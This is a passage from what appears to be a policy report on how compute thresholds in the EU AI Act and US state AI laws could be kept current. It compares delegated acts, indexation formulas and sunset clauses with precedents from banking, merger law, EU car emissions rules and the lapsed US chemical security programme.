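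The Commission's power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time, but any number the Commission has already changed would stay changed.

Article 51(3) sets no date by which the Commission must review the number, which makes the duty hard to enforce. A 2012 EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline while it studied their economic effects. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. A government that sued over the compute threshold would have a weaker case, because the Commission could reply that a change was not yet necessary.

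### Who can change the number in American states

California's SB 53 gives an agency only the power to recommend changes. Each year the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are still suitable, and report to the legislature. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

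If legislators pass a bill in response that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the figure of 10²⁶, which first appeared in President Biden's order, will be more than four years old. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen another threefold between the department's report and the change in the law.

New York and Illinois also wrote 10²⁶ into their statutes. New York's RAISE Act sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but an agency's general power to make rules does not normally let it replace a number that the legislature chose. Changing the threshold in either state would therefore usually take another bill. This can be quick if the legislature and governor already agree, as when New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act's definitions about three months after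 the governor signed it.

### The EU's number from 2023 to 2026

EU negotiators settled on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, when outside estimates put only one or two models above it. By February 2025, the models Epoch AI placed above it included OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Large 2, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025).

Mistral is French, and the French government was the first known to have pressed for a change. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a document of 20 January 2025 in which the government asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties on developers began that August. France also asked for a pause in new legislation, which is compatible with the first request because a delegated act changes the number without reopening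 the law.

Germany also wanted a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July that both governments hoped to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. A revision also had support beyond those who wanted lighter rules, including from experts such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

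The duties began in August 2025 with the number unchanged. In October, Germany proposed in a letter that the EU revise its criteria for systemic risk and look beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

The Commission seems to have planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and to leave the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk for later. Those criteria are in an annex to the Act. The Commission uses them to classify individual models whatever their compute, and it can amend them under a separate power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given the criteria low priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same document, lists a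 review of the compute threshold among the priorities.

However, a review may not lead to a change. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to do so and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

Parliament and the Council then had their own chance to change the 10²⁵ threshold but did not. On 8 July 2026 they adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended many other parts of the AI Act, including Article 97. The Commission had proposed that law the previous November, so the full legislative process took less than eight months, barely longer than a delegated act takes with every possible delay. Legislators hurried because some of the AI Act's duties were due to begin in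 August.

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states advise on the Act. The Commission presented a survey of technological developments, but the summary mentions no plan for a new threshold. Five days later, the Act's scientific panel held only its second regular meeting (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

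### The advice to move to 10²⁶

The most detailed public advice to the Commission is the JRC study by Erben and colleagues. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They thought it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, whereas 10²⁵ would also cover older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

They admitted that nobody knew how many models that would be. Their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. The case for a higher number depends less on these forecasts than on the purpose they chose, since even 30 models are too many if the regulator wants 20 at most.

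At each review, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much better algorithms have reduced the compute that models need. It would then set a number to last until the next review. If reviews took place every six months, that number would have to allow for the largest training runs roughly doubling in size. Between reviews, the regulator would publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, because a large training run takes two to six months and a developer needs to know which rules will apply when it ends.

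The study also considers a permanent body that could change the number at any time, and on balance favors this over relying on scheduled reviews. Staff who continuously follow the subject learn more than a committee that meets twice a year, and a sudden improvement in algorithms may require a change before the next meeting. But developers would have less warning of changes. Under either system, a company might time its announcements to influence the next number.

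If the threshold had been raised to 10²⁶ in August 2025 without the reviews, growth in training runs would have cancelled out the increase by early 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that at the end of 2028 there will be at least four times as many models above 10²⁶ as Erben and colleagues wanted to cover. The promise to keep revising the threshold matters more than whether to adopt 10²⁶, which has been the subject of much of the public argument.

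### Why an agency may leave its number alone

One reason is legal certainty. Suppose a developer begins a four-month training run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations in March, and in May the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. The developer then has all the duties for systemic risk and hasn't budgeted for any of them. If the Commission had raised the threshold instead, a developer just above the old threshold would only have prepared for duties that no longer applied.

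Certainty is therefore a much stronger argument against lowering a threshold than against raising it. A lower threshold could also cover models that developers released years earlier. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator might have to exempt models by date of development, which would complicate the rule. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

There is also no agreement on whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Article 51(3) gives better algorithms as one example of a reason to change it, which points to a lower threshold, but its aim of reflecting the state of the art points to a higher one as training runs grow. If 10²⁵ was right for both purposes in December 2023, then after three years of drift at the rates used earlier, a new threshold of 10²⁶ would be 9 times too low for a law about the leading models and 270 times too high for one about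 a fixed capability.

Technical experts start from different purposes, so they can't settle this by measuring more carefully. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop training runs that could produce uncontrollable systems. It praises the EU for letting the Commission revise its threshold quickly, but points out that an expert panel would still need a way to choose the new number. It suggests testing models on a broad set of abilities and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before.

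Suppose a model first reached some score with 10²⁵ operations, and a later model reaches it with 4 × 10²⁴. The panel would lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴, or further to leave a margin for error in the tests. In the EU, this method would only lower the threshold, while the JRC study's advice would raise it for as long as training runs keep growing. An official who chooses between them is making a political decision about the law's purpose, and may prefer to leave it to elected politicians.

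A shortage of staff has a similar effect. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If a full evaluation took four people three months, the unit could complete 36 a year if its staff did nothing else. But they have a lot of other work. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the bans on manipulative AI systems and some kinds of social scoring began on the same day, with the AI Office sharing the work with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

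An overworked regulator has a reason to raise the threshold, because it would then have fewer models to supervise. But changing the threshold requires collecting evidence, consulting the member states and defending the new number, and urgent incidents will usually take priority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics had complained by October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An open letter to EU leaders in November called for more capacity to check what developers declare, including their use of compute. Without such checks, the Commission would base a new threshold on figures supplied by the companies it regulates.

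Companies also lobby over the number. They want delay when an update would bring more of their products under the rule, but in the EU they have pushed for a faster update that would raise the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper by Microsoft's German subsidiary, urges the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10²⁶, ideally before 2 August 2025. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying, shows that the company sent the paper to the economy ministry on 23 June.

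Microsoft also asked the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer uses a fifth of its compute on such data, excluding it has the same effect as raising the threshold by 25 per cent, and the two requests together would have amounted to a 12.5-fold increase. A change in what counts attracts less attention than a change in the number, and the Commission can make it by revising its guidelines, without giving Parliament or the Council three months to object.

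In the American states, delay may suit developers better. A developer whose strongest products are just below 10²⁶ would gain nothing from an update that lowered the threshold. If companies push for quick increases and slow reductions, an agency that listens mainly to them will only raise the threshold.

### Late adoption of the final Basel III rules

Banking regulators have often updated their rules late. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III, which limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models, partly through the output floor. Countries were to apply it from January 2022. During the pandemic the committee postponed this to January 2023, and only some of its members met the new deadline.

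**Adoption of the final Basel III reforms, as of the end of 2025**

| Jurisdiction | Progress |
|---|---|
| Australia | Applied most of the reforms from January 2023 |
| Canada | Began in 2023; in February 2025 halted planned increases in the output floor indefinitely |
| Japan | Applied them to large international banks by March 2024 |
| European Union | Applied most of them from January 2025; postponed the rules on trading risk to 2026 and then to 2027 |
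| United Kingdom | First planned for January 2025; after three postponements, planned for January 2027 |
| United States | Proposed rules in July 2023; no final rule |

This was a failure to update. The old rules stayed in force while each country waited for the others, so nobody had to argue that they were better. British and European officials cited uncertainty about American plans and worried that their banks would be at a disadvantage. The delay also gave banks in the United States time to weaken the update. They campaigned against the 2023 proposal, which would have raised capital requirements for the largest of them by about 19 per cent. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, announced a revised plan with an increase of about 9 per cent, but the regulators did not finalise that either.

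The European Commission twice postponed the trading rules by delegated act, in July 2024 and June 2025, so it can use such powers promptly when it wants to. Lobbying alone is a poor explanation for why it has left the AI threshold unchanged, because companies asked for lighter treatment in both cases and only the banks had got it by late 2026. The banks' request was simpler, though, because a postponement needs only a new date, while a new compute threshold requires deciding which models the law is meant to cover.

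### The American bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

An update can also move a number too far or in the wrong direction. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Act let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) raise that threshold only for some requirements, including plans for winding up a failed bank, and only if a council of regulators recommended it. The Fed did not use this power in the next eight years.

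By then even supporters of the law thought $50 billion was too low. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Fed's work on bank regulation, suggested in 2014 that a higher threshold might be better for some requirements. So did Barney Frank, one of the law's two main authors, who joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress that year to raise the number, arguing that banks like his posed little risk to the financial system.

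In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Drift can explain only a small part of this increase. Total assets at American banks had grown by a little over a third since 2010, so a threshold that kept pace would have been about $70 billion. The rest reflected Congress's judgment that mid-sized banks needed less supervision. Congress let the Fed keep stricter requirements for banks above $100 billion if it saw a need, but in 2019 the Fed relaxed most of them.

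SVB's assets grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2017, just over the old threshold, to about $212 billion at the end of 2022, still under the new one. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later.

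Barr's official review, published that April, blamed SVB's managers first and the Fed's supervisors second. It also found that the changes of 2018 and 2019 had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have been about 9 per cent short, which would have forced it to act or alerted its supervisors.

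Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes at the Fed, denied that they had contributed to the failure. Good arguments support him. The two days of withdrawals came to about 85 per cent of SVB's deposits, far more than the liquidity rule was designed to cover. The Fed's 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates would fall, so it would not have exposed the bank's main weakness. Losses of about $15 billion on bonds that SVB intended to hold to maturity would not have reduced its official capital under either set of rules. The old threshold would probably have brought SVB under closer scrutiny several years earlier, but it's much less certain that this would have saved the bank.

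Congress made the 2018 change itself, so the change is not evidence that agencies choose worse numbers than legislatures do. Putting the number in a statute did not protect it from the banks it covered, which could lobby Congress as easily as the Fed. The long period without change may have made the eventual increase larger. If the Fed had moved its part of the threshold to $70 billion or $100 billion when its own officials thought $50 billion was too low, Congress would have had less reason to raise the whole threshold fivefold. The EU could repeat this mistake. Each year that the Commission leaves 10²⁵ unchanged strengthens the case for a large increase, which Parliament and the Council can make by ordinary legislation whatever the Commission thinks.

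The Fed's remaining discretion did not prevent the problem either, because the officials who held it in 2019 agreed with Congress. But it meant their successors could reverse course without a new law. In July 2023 the Fed and two other regulators included stricter capital rules for all banks above $100 billion in their Basel III proposal, which they had still not finalised at the end of 2025.

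## Thresholds that move by formula

Under indexation, the European Commission would not have to make the decision it has been putting off. The legislature writes a formula into the law that ties the threshold to some outside quantity, so officials only have to look up a figure and publish the result. For an AI law, the obvious quantity is the size of the largest training run. No AI law uses such a formula yet, but American merger law and European car standards do.

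### Merger thresholds and national output

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and wait, so that officials can check whether the deal would harm competition. In 2000 Congress tied the size thresholds to gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents and companies produce in a year:

Threshold = original threshold × (latest GNP / GNP in the base year)

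GNP is now about 2.68 times its base-year level, so the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) lists $133.9 million where Congress wrote $50 million, and $535.5 million where it wrote $200 million. Without the formula, companies would have to report deals much smaller, relative to the economy, than the ones Congress had in mind.

Congress chose a different index for filing fees. The fees follow consumer prices, while the deal sizes that determine which fee applies follow GNP, which rises with output as well as prices. Since 2022 those deal sizes have risen by 17 per cent and the highest fee by only 9 per cent. A legislature that indexes a number still has to decide what the number is for, but only once, when it passes the law.

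GNP is a good index partly because no merging company can noticeably change it. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions. But companies can still adjust a deal to keep it below the threshold. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found in 2021 that drug companies' purchases of firms with competing projects clustered just below it. Indexing the threshold changes where such deals cluster but doesn't remove the incentive to stay below it.

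Moving a threshold by formula also gives companies a small new opportunity to avoid it by timing their deals. The threshold in force when a merger closes determines whether the parties must file, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. A $130 million deal was above the old threshold of $126.4 million but below the new one, so the parties could avoid filing by closing on or after 17 February 2026. Few deals fall into that gap because the threshold rose by only 5.9 per cent that year. Training runs grow much faster, at 4.5-fold a year, so a threshold that followed them would rise in eight months by as much as the merger threshold has risen since its base year.

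### Car targets and average weight

The EU's carbon dioxide targets for cars depend on weight, much as American fuel-economy targets depend on footprint. But the EU also corrects for growth in the average car. Mock, Tietge and Dornoff (2018), in *Adjusting for vehicle mass and size in European post-2020 CO2 targets*, give the formula for a manufacturer's target:

E = E₀ + a × (M − M₀)

E₀ is the target for the whole fleet, M is the average mass of the manufacturer's cars, and M₀ is a reference mass representing the average car on the market. The slope, a, is how much more the manufacturer's cars may emit for each extra kilogram of average mass. For 2020, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) set E₀ at 95 grams per kilometre, a at 0.0333 and M₀ at 1,379.88 kg. A manufacturer whose cars averaged 100 kg more than the reference mass therefore had a target of 98.3 grams per kilometre.

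If other manufacturers' cars are lighter than the reference by the same amount, the differences cancel out and the fleet target stays at 95. But if every manufacturer adds 100 kg, every target rises by 3.3 grams and the fleet target loosens without a vote. Raising M₀ by 100 kg brings the average back to 95. The EU therefore recalculates M₀ from new registrations, every three years at first and every two years from 2025. In 2022 it rose to 1,398.50 kg, which tightened the target for a car of any given weight by 0.6 grams. The Commission also lowered M₀ after the average car became lighter in 2014 to 2016.

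The reference mass, M₀, comes from earlier years because manufacturers want to know their targets in advance, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 7.9.2023 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2023) explains. M₀ is therefore always too low while cars are getting heavier. Transport & Environment's *Why the EU should stop giving weaker CO2 targets to heavier cars* puts the delay at two to seven years and calculates that it loosened the 2020 fleet target from 95 to 97 grams. Transport & Environment is a campaign group that wants to abolish the weight adjustment, but its arithmetic follows from the formula.

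The EU has removed this error for vans. From 2025, the legal formula calculates the difference between the average of all manufacturers' targets and the fleet target, then subtracts it from each manufacturer's target. The average then matches the fleet target exactly, but a manufacturer can't be sure of its own target until the year's registrations have been counted. Any indexed threshold involves this choice between using current data and giving advance notice.

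Updating M₀ protects the fleet target but does little to stop an individual manufacturer from adding weight. If a company with a tenth of the market adds 100 kg to every car, its own target rises by 3.3 grams at once. The reference mass rises by only 10 kg, some years later, and that increase mostly tightens competitors' targets. Mock and colleagues calculated that by 2016 a car 100 kg heavier than another typically emitted about 4 grams more, while the slope then in force raised its target by almost 4.6 grams. The average manufacturer therefore had a reason to sell heavier cars.

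They also found that manufacturers could game the years that supply the data. The Commission had proposed to derive the targets for 2025 and 2030 from manufacturers' targets in 2021, using a reference mass fixed in advance at 1,380 kg. Heavier cars in 2020 and 2021 would have given the whole industry looser targets for a decade. The final law instead uses the actual average mass of cars registered in 2021.

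A formula can also produce results its drafters would not have predicted. For 2025 to 2029, the slope depends on how emissions varied with weight among cars sold in 2021. By then so many heavy cars were electric or plug-in hybrids that emissions fell as weight rose, and the slope became negative. Transport & Environment (2024) reports that makers of heavier cars now face stricter targets. A reference mass set too low now tightens the fleet target. The group had earlier forecast that it would weaken the target by 1.8 grams in these years.

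Someone still has to publish each new value, and in the EU this takes a delegated act. The law gave the Commission until 31 October 2022 to set the reference mass for vans in 2024, and until 31 October 2024 to set the values for 2025. The Commission adopted both late, in September 2023 and December 2024, and it had only an average to calculate.

It also had good data from a register of new cars, and nobody keeps a comparable register of AI training runs. For the 2024 figures, national authorities reported every new car, and 53 of 111 carmakers sent in corrections, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026). A Swedish check on cars already in use found that one group of models emitted 6 grams more than the figure in their papers, and the Commission corrected the data. The process took until July 2026.

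### A tenth of the largest training run

Researchers have suggested tying compute thresholds to the frontier since before the first one became law. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed starting at the compute used for models such as GPT-4 and then reviewing the number regularly. Erben and colleagues describe a version that needs no review, with the threshold one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, below the largest known training run:

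Threshold = largest known training run / 10

Suppose such a law takes effect when the largest training run uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the largest run then grows about 4.5-fold a year. The leading developer publishes its compute figure in the first year, then trains a larger model in the second and keeps that figure secret.

**An indexed threshold over two years, the second with a secret run**

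| Date | Largest run so far | Largest known run | Threshold | Threshold if every run were public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| After one year | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 4 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

A smaller company that trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the third year is subject to all the duties, although its training run is less than 4% the size of the largest. If the leading company then publishes the training compute of its next model, 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations, the threshold rises twentyfold and the smaller company's next model may be subject to no duties.

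As long as developers do publish, this formula's main attraction is a steady workload. If all training runs grow at the same rate, the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays the same, whatever that rate is. Kumar and Manning forecast the effect of a rule that would identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model at least a tenth as large. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to cover. The number above any fixed threshold, by contrast, keeps growing.

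The range reflects uncertainty about how fast compute grows, what share of it goes into the largest model and how developers divide the rest. Kumar and Manning assume that this division will roughly follow its past pattern. Their figure for 2024 is 31, about twice the later medians, because they fixed that year's largest run at the size of GPT-4o. The count evidently depends a lot on the largest model. If one company trained a model with more than ten times as much compute as anyone else's, the rule would cover that model and exempt all its rivals.

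### Who controls the index

A car company has limited influence over the average weight of Europe's cars, and a merging company has almost none over GNP. But the leading AI developer would control the entire index used to set an AI threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might disclose information strategically to influence the threshold.

It is less clear which way they would push it. The leader's largest model is above the threshold in any case. The leader could keep that model's size secret, which would hold the threshold down and leave smaller competitors with more duties. It could also publish or exaggerate the size to raise the threshold and free its own mid-sized models. The motive to raise the threshold may well be stronger, since most developers sell models of several sizes. Ordinary commercial secrecy could also make the index unreliable.

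The regulator could use outside estimates, but these differ too much. The late-2026 figures of 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁶ for leading models would put the threshold at 10²⁶ or 3 × 10²⁵. The regulator could instead require developers to report their largest runs confidentially. But anyone could work out the size of the largest run by multiplying the published threshold by ten, unless the regulator rounded the threshold heavily.

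Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across frontier models instead of a single run, which would make manipulation harder. For example, the formula could use the geometric mean of the five largest runs, each from a different developer. If one developer exaggerated its figure tenfold, the threshold would rise by a factor of only 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. But this method needs reliable figures from five companies, and it is already hard to get a reliable figure from one.

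A legislature could avoid relying on disclosures by writing a schedule into the law, such as a 4.5-fold increase every year. Nobody could game the schedule, and developers would know every future threshold. But if training runs grew only threefold a year, the threshold would be 3.4 times too high after three years, and someone would have to decide to correct it.

### Planning a training run

Erben and colleagues also object that an indexed threshold makes planning harder, since a developer would not know where the threshold will be when its model is finished. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the largest run to date can't shrink. Unless someone corrects a mistaken figure, the threshold can only rise, so at worst a developer prepares for duties that no longer apply.

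The law could remove most of this uncertainty by applying the threshold in force on the day training begins, or by basing the threshold on the previous year's largest run, as the EU's formula uses cars from earlier years. But if the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of last year's largest run is only about a forty-fifth of this year's. Legislators could choose a higher fraction to allow for that, but it would be right only while growth stayed at the same pace.

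### Dangerous models that fall below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the first year of the example, and the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The model is above the threshold of 2 × 10²⁵, so the developer has duties under the regulation. A year later the threshold is 9 × 10²⁵, and another developer can release an equally dangerous model, trained with the same number of operations, without any of those duties. Better algorithms make this worse because they reduce the number of operations needed to train such a model.

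This may be acceptable in the EU, where the law aims at the most advanced models, but it would defeat the purpose of the American laws. Erben and colleagues would rely on other kinds of regulation once a capability has spread to smaller models, and some dangers will shrink as society adapts. But a law that automatically stops covering models may do so before society has adapted to them.

Keeping a fixed threshold alongside the moving one achieves nothing if both trigger the same duties. Suppose the law covers any model above either the moving threshold or a fixed 2 × 10²⁵. After the first year, every model above the moving threshold is also above the fixed one, so the moving threshold has no effect and the regulator's workload grows as before. If the law instead covers only models that exceed both, the fixed threshold makes no difference, and the dangerous model is still exempt.

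Two thresholds help only if they trigger different duties. The 15 or so models a year above the moving threshold could face full evaluation, while those between the two thresholds would need only a short test for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A model that failed the test would be subject to the full duties whatever its size.

The lower threshold would also have to fall over time if it is meant to catch a fixed capability. If it fell threefold a year, it would drop from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ in two years, and the moving threshold should by then be about 180 times as high. A great many models would lie between the two, most of them harmless and many from small companies, so the test would have to be cheap. It would also have to be reliable when developers run it themselves, and the leading laboratories' own biological tests are not yet that reliable.

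## Sunset and review clauses

With a formula, legislators decide once how a threshold will change. A sunset clause makes them revisit that decision, because the rule ends on a set date unless they renew it. A review clause only requires officials to examine the rule by a set date, and the rule stays in force whatever they find.

A sunset clause can end a whole law or only a number in it. If all of California's SB 53 expired in 2030, developers' duties would end. If only its threshold of 10²⁶ operations expired, the duties would remain in the statute, but nothing would determine who had them, so the legislature would need to name a fallback number in advance.

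**What happens to a compute threshold if the legislature does nothing**

| Design | Result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The whole law expires | All duties end | Developers the law covered |
| Only the number expires, with no fallback | The duties remain but probably apply to nobody | Developers the law covered |
| Only the number expires, and a lower one replaces it | The law covers more models | People who want wider coverage |
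| Officials must review the law, which continues | The old number stays | Depends on the direction of drift |

Under a review clause, delay in updating the threshold helps developers if the law targets a fixed danger, because an outdated threshold then covers too few models. If the law targets the leading models, as in the EU, an outdated threshold covers too many, so delay hurts developers.

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default. Passing a law takes far more effort than blocking one, so a temporary law is easier for its opponents to end, because they only have to block its renewal instead of passing a repeal.

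### What happens when laws come up for renewal

Legal scholars disagree about whether expiry dates improve laws. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make major American statutes temporary, so that Congress has a reason to keep them current. Gersen considers temporary laws most useful for new and poorly understood risks, because legislators can decide again once they know more. AI poses risks of this kind. But Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

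The largest body of evidence comes from American states, many of which set expiry dates for agencies and licensing boards. Staff or auditors review each one and advise the legislature to renew it, change it or let it end. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states. The states ended 104 of the boards and laws, or 21 per cent. Ohio accounts for 79 of these because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, the share was about 11 per cent, and four ended nothing in 48 reviews.

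A high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality, because most boards may have deserved to survive. For a threshold, how often renewal brings a change matters more. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 reports, a sample they call nonscientific. Twelve ended in renewal, seven of them with significant changes or recommendations.

The evidence on savings is also mixed. A Nevada study they cite put Texas's savings from sunset reviews at $783.7 million over 27 years, against $28.6 million spent on the reviews. But a comparison of states with and without sunset laws found no statistically significant difference in spending. Five states had repealed their sunset laws by 2010, and Florida did so in 2011. Each review also takes several hundred to several thousand hours of work, so a state without staff to spare would benefit less.

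Congress rarely sets up such reviews, and its temporary laws have had very different outcomes. Its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expired after ten years, despite proposals to keep it. The 2017 tax law's cuts to individual income taxes, set out in 23 sections, were due to expire at the end of 2025. Critics said at the time that the expiry dates only made the law look cheaper and that a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. The prospect of a tax rise led Congress to act on time, but legislators could prevent the rise without asking whether the existing rates were right.

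Terrorism insurance is a better example of an updated threshold. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' terrorism losses, at first for three years. Insurers and property owners wanted the programme to continue, so legislators could demand new terms for renewing it. In its 2005 and 2015 renewals, Congress raised the total loss at which federal payments begin from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million in 2020. In 2019 it extended the programme to 2027 but left that threshold unchanged.

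Even here, Gersen's verdict on the programme's first years is mixed. Insurers are supposed to be more honest when they know they will face the same legislators again. Yet they told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike natural disasters, without stressing that private insurers had long needed government help with disasters too. Gersen also warns that companies may behave differently while a law is temporary, so evidence from that period may be a poor guide to how a permanent law would work. An AI developer, for example, could hold back its riskiest release until legislators decide whether to keep the law.

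Legislators sometimes add a sunset clause to win over opponents, who will get a second chance to defeat the law. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether this works. They gave 1,639 American adults a description of a health law with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. The law had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that made expiry depend on an evaluation. The clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. Legislators may react differently from the public, and people may feel differently about AI than about health. Still, a sponsor who adds a sunset clause to win votes risks a lapse in the law and may not gain the support.

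### The chemical security programme that lapsed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) closely parallel an AI law with a compute threshold. The US Department of Homeland Security created them in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. It listed more than 300 chemicals and set threshold quantities based on how an attacker might use them. A site that held or planned to hold a listed chemical at or above a threshold had to report to the department, which then decided whether the site was high-risk.

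The threshold was therefore a first filter, which is how Heim and Koessler wanted compute to be used. By 2023 the department's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, CISA, had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. The high-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards, covering matters such as fences, access and background checks, and CISA was supposed to inspect them every two years.

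Congress had extended the programme four times with bipartisan support, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. Because Congress had left the threshold quantities to the department, legislators could renew the programme without discussing them, and the department kept them essentially as it had set them in 2007.

In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the CFATS programme for another two years. The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no senator objects, and Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Rand Paul objected. The Senate could still have held an ordinary vote, which takes longer, but it spent its last day before the summer break on a defence bill. The programme expired on 28 July.

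Almost everyone had wanted to avoid the lapse, including the regulated companies. 3E, a compliance firm, reports that the chemical industry's main associations backed a later attempt to revive the programme through an amendment to a defence bill. The roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme, and CISA asked companies to keep their security measures in place anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Four months later, CISA's head of chemical security, Kelly Murray, noted that the country had no such regulatory programme for the first time in 15 years (Murray, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*).

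More than three years later it still has none. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Chemical Security*, a review of what had happened since. It found that CISA can no longer inspect sites, make companies report their chemicals or order them to fix a weakness. Each company decides for itself how much security it needs.

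Companies and CISA officials told GAO that the worst loss was the checking of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't see. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, at a cost of around $500,000 a year. A match doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack, but 13 matches among people with access to dangerous chemicals are enough to justify that cost. GAO recommended voluntary vetting as a replacement, but the department refused, citing privacy, legal and resource problems.

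Nobody knows how much less secure the sites have become, because CISA has not assessed the effects. CISA also lost its source of inspection data when the programme ended, and GAO judged the older records too unreliable to use. Congress would therefore have less evidence for a new version of the programme than it had in 2023. Separately from the lapse, wider government cuts reduced CISA's chemical security staff from 214 to 52 between 2024 and 2025, which also reduced the voluntary help.

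### Review dates in the AI Act

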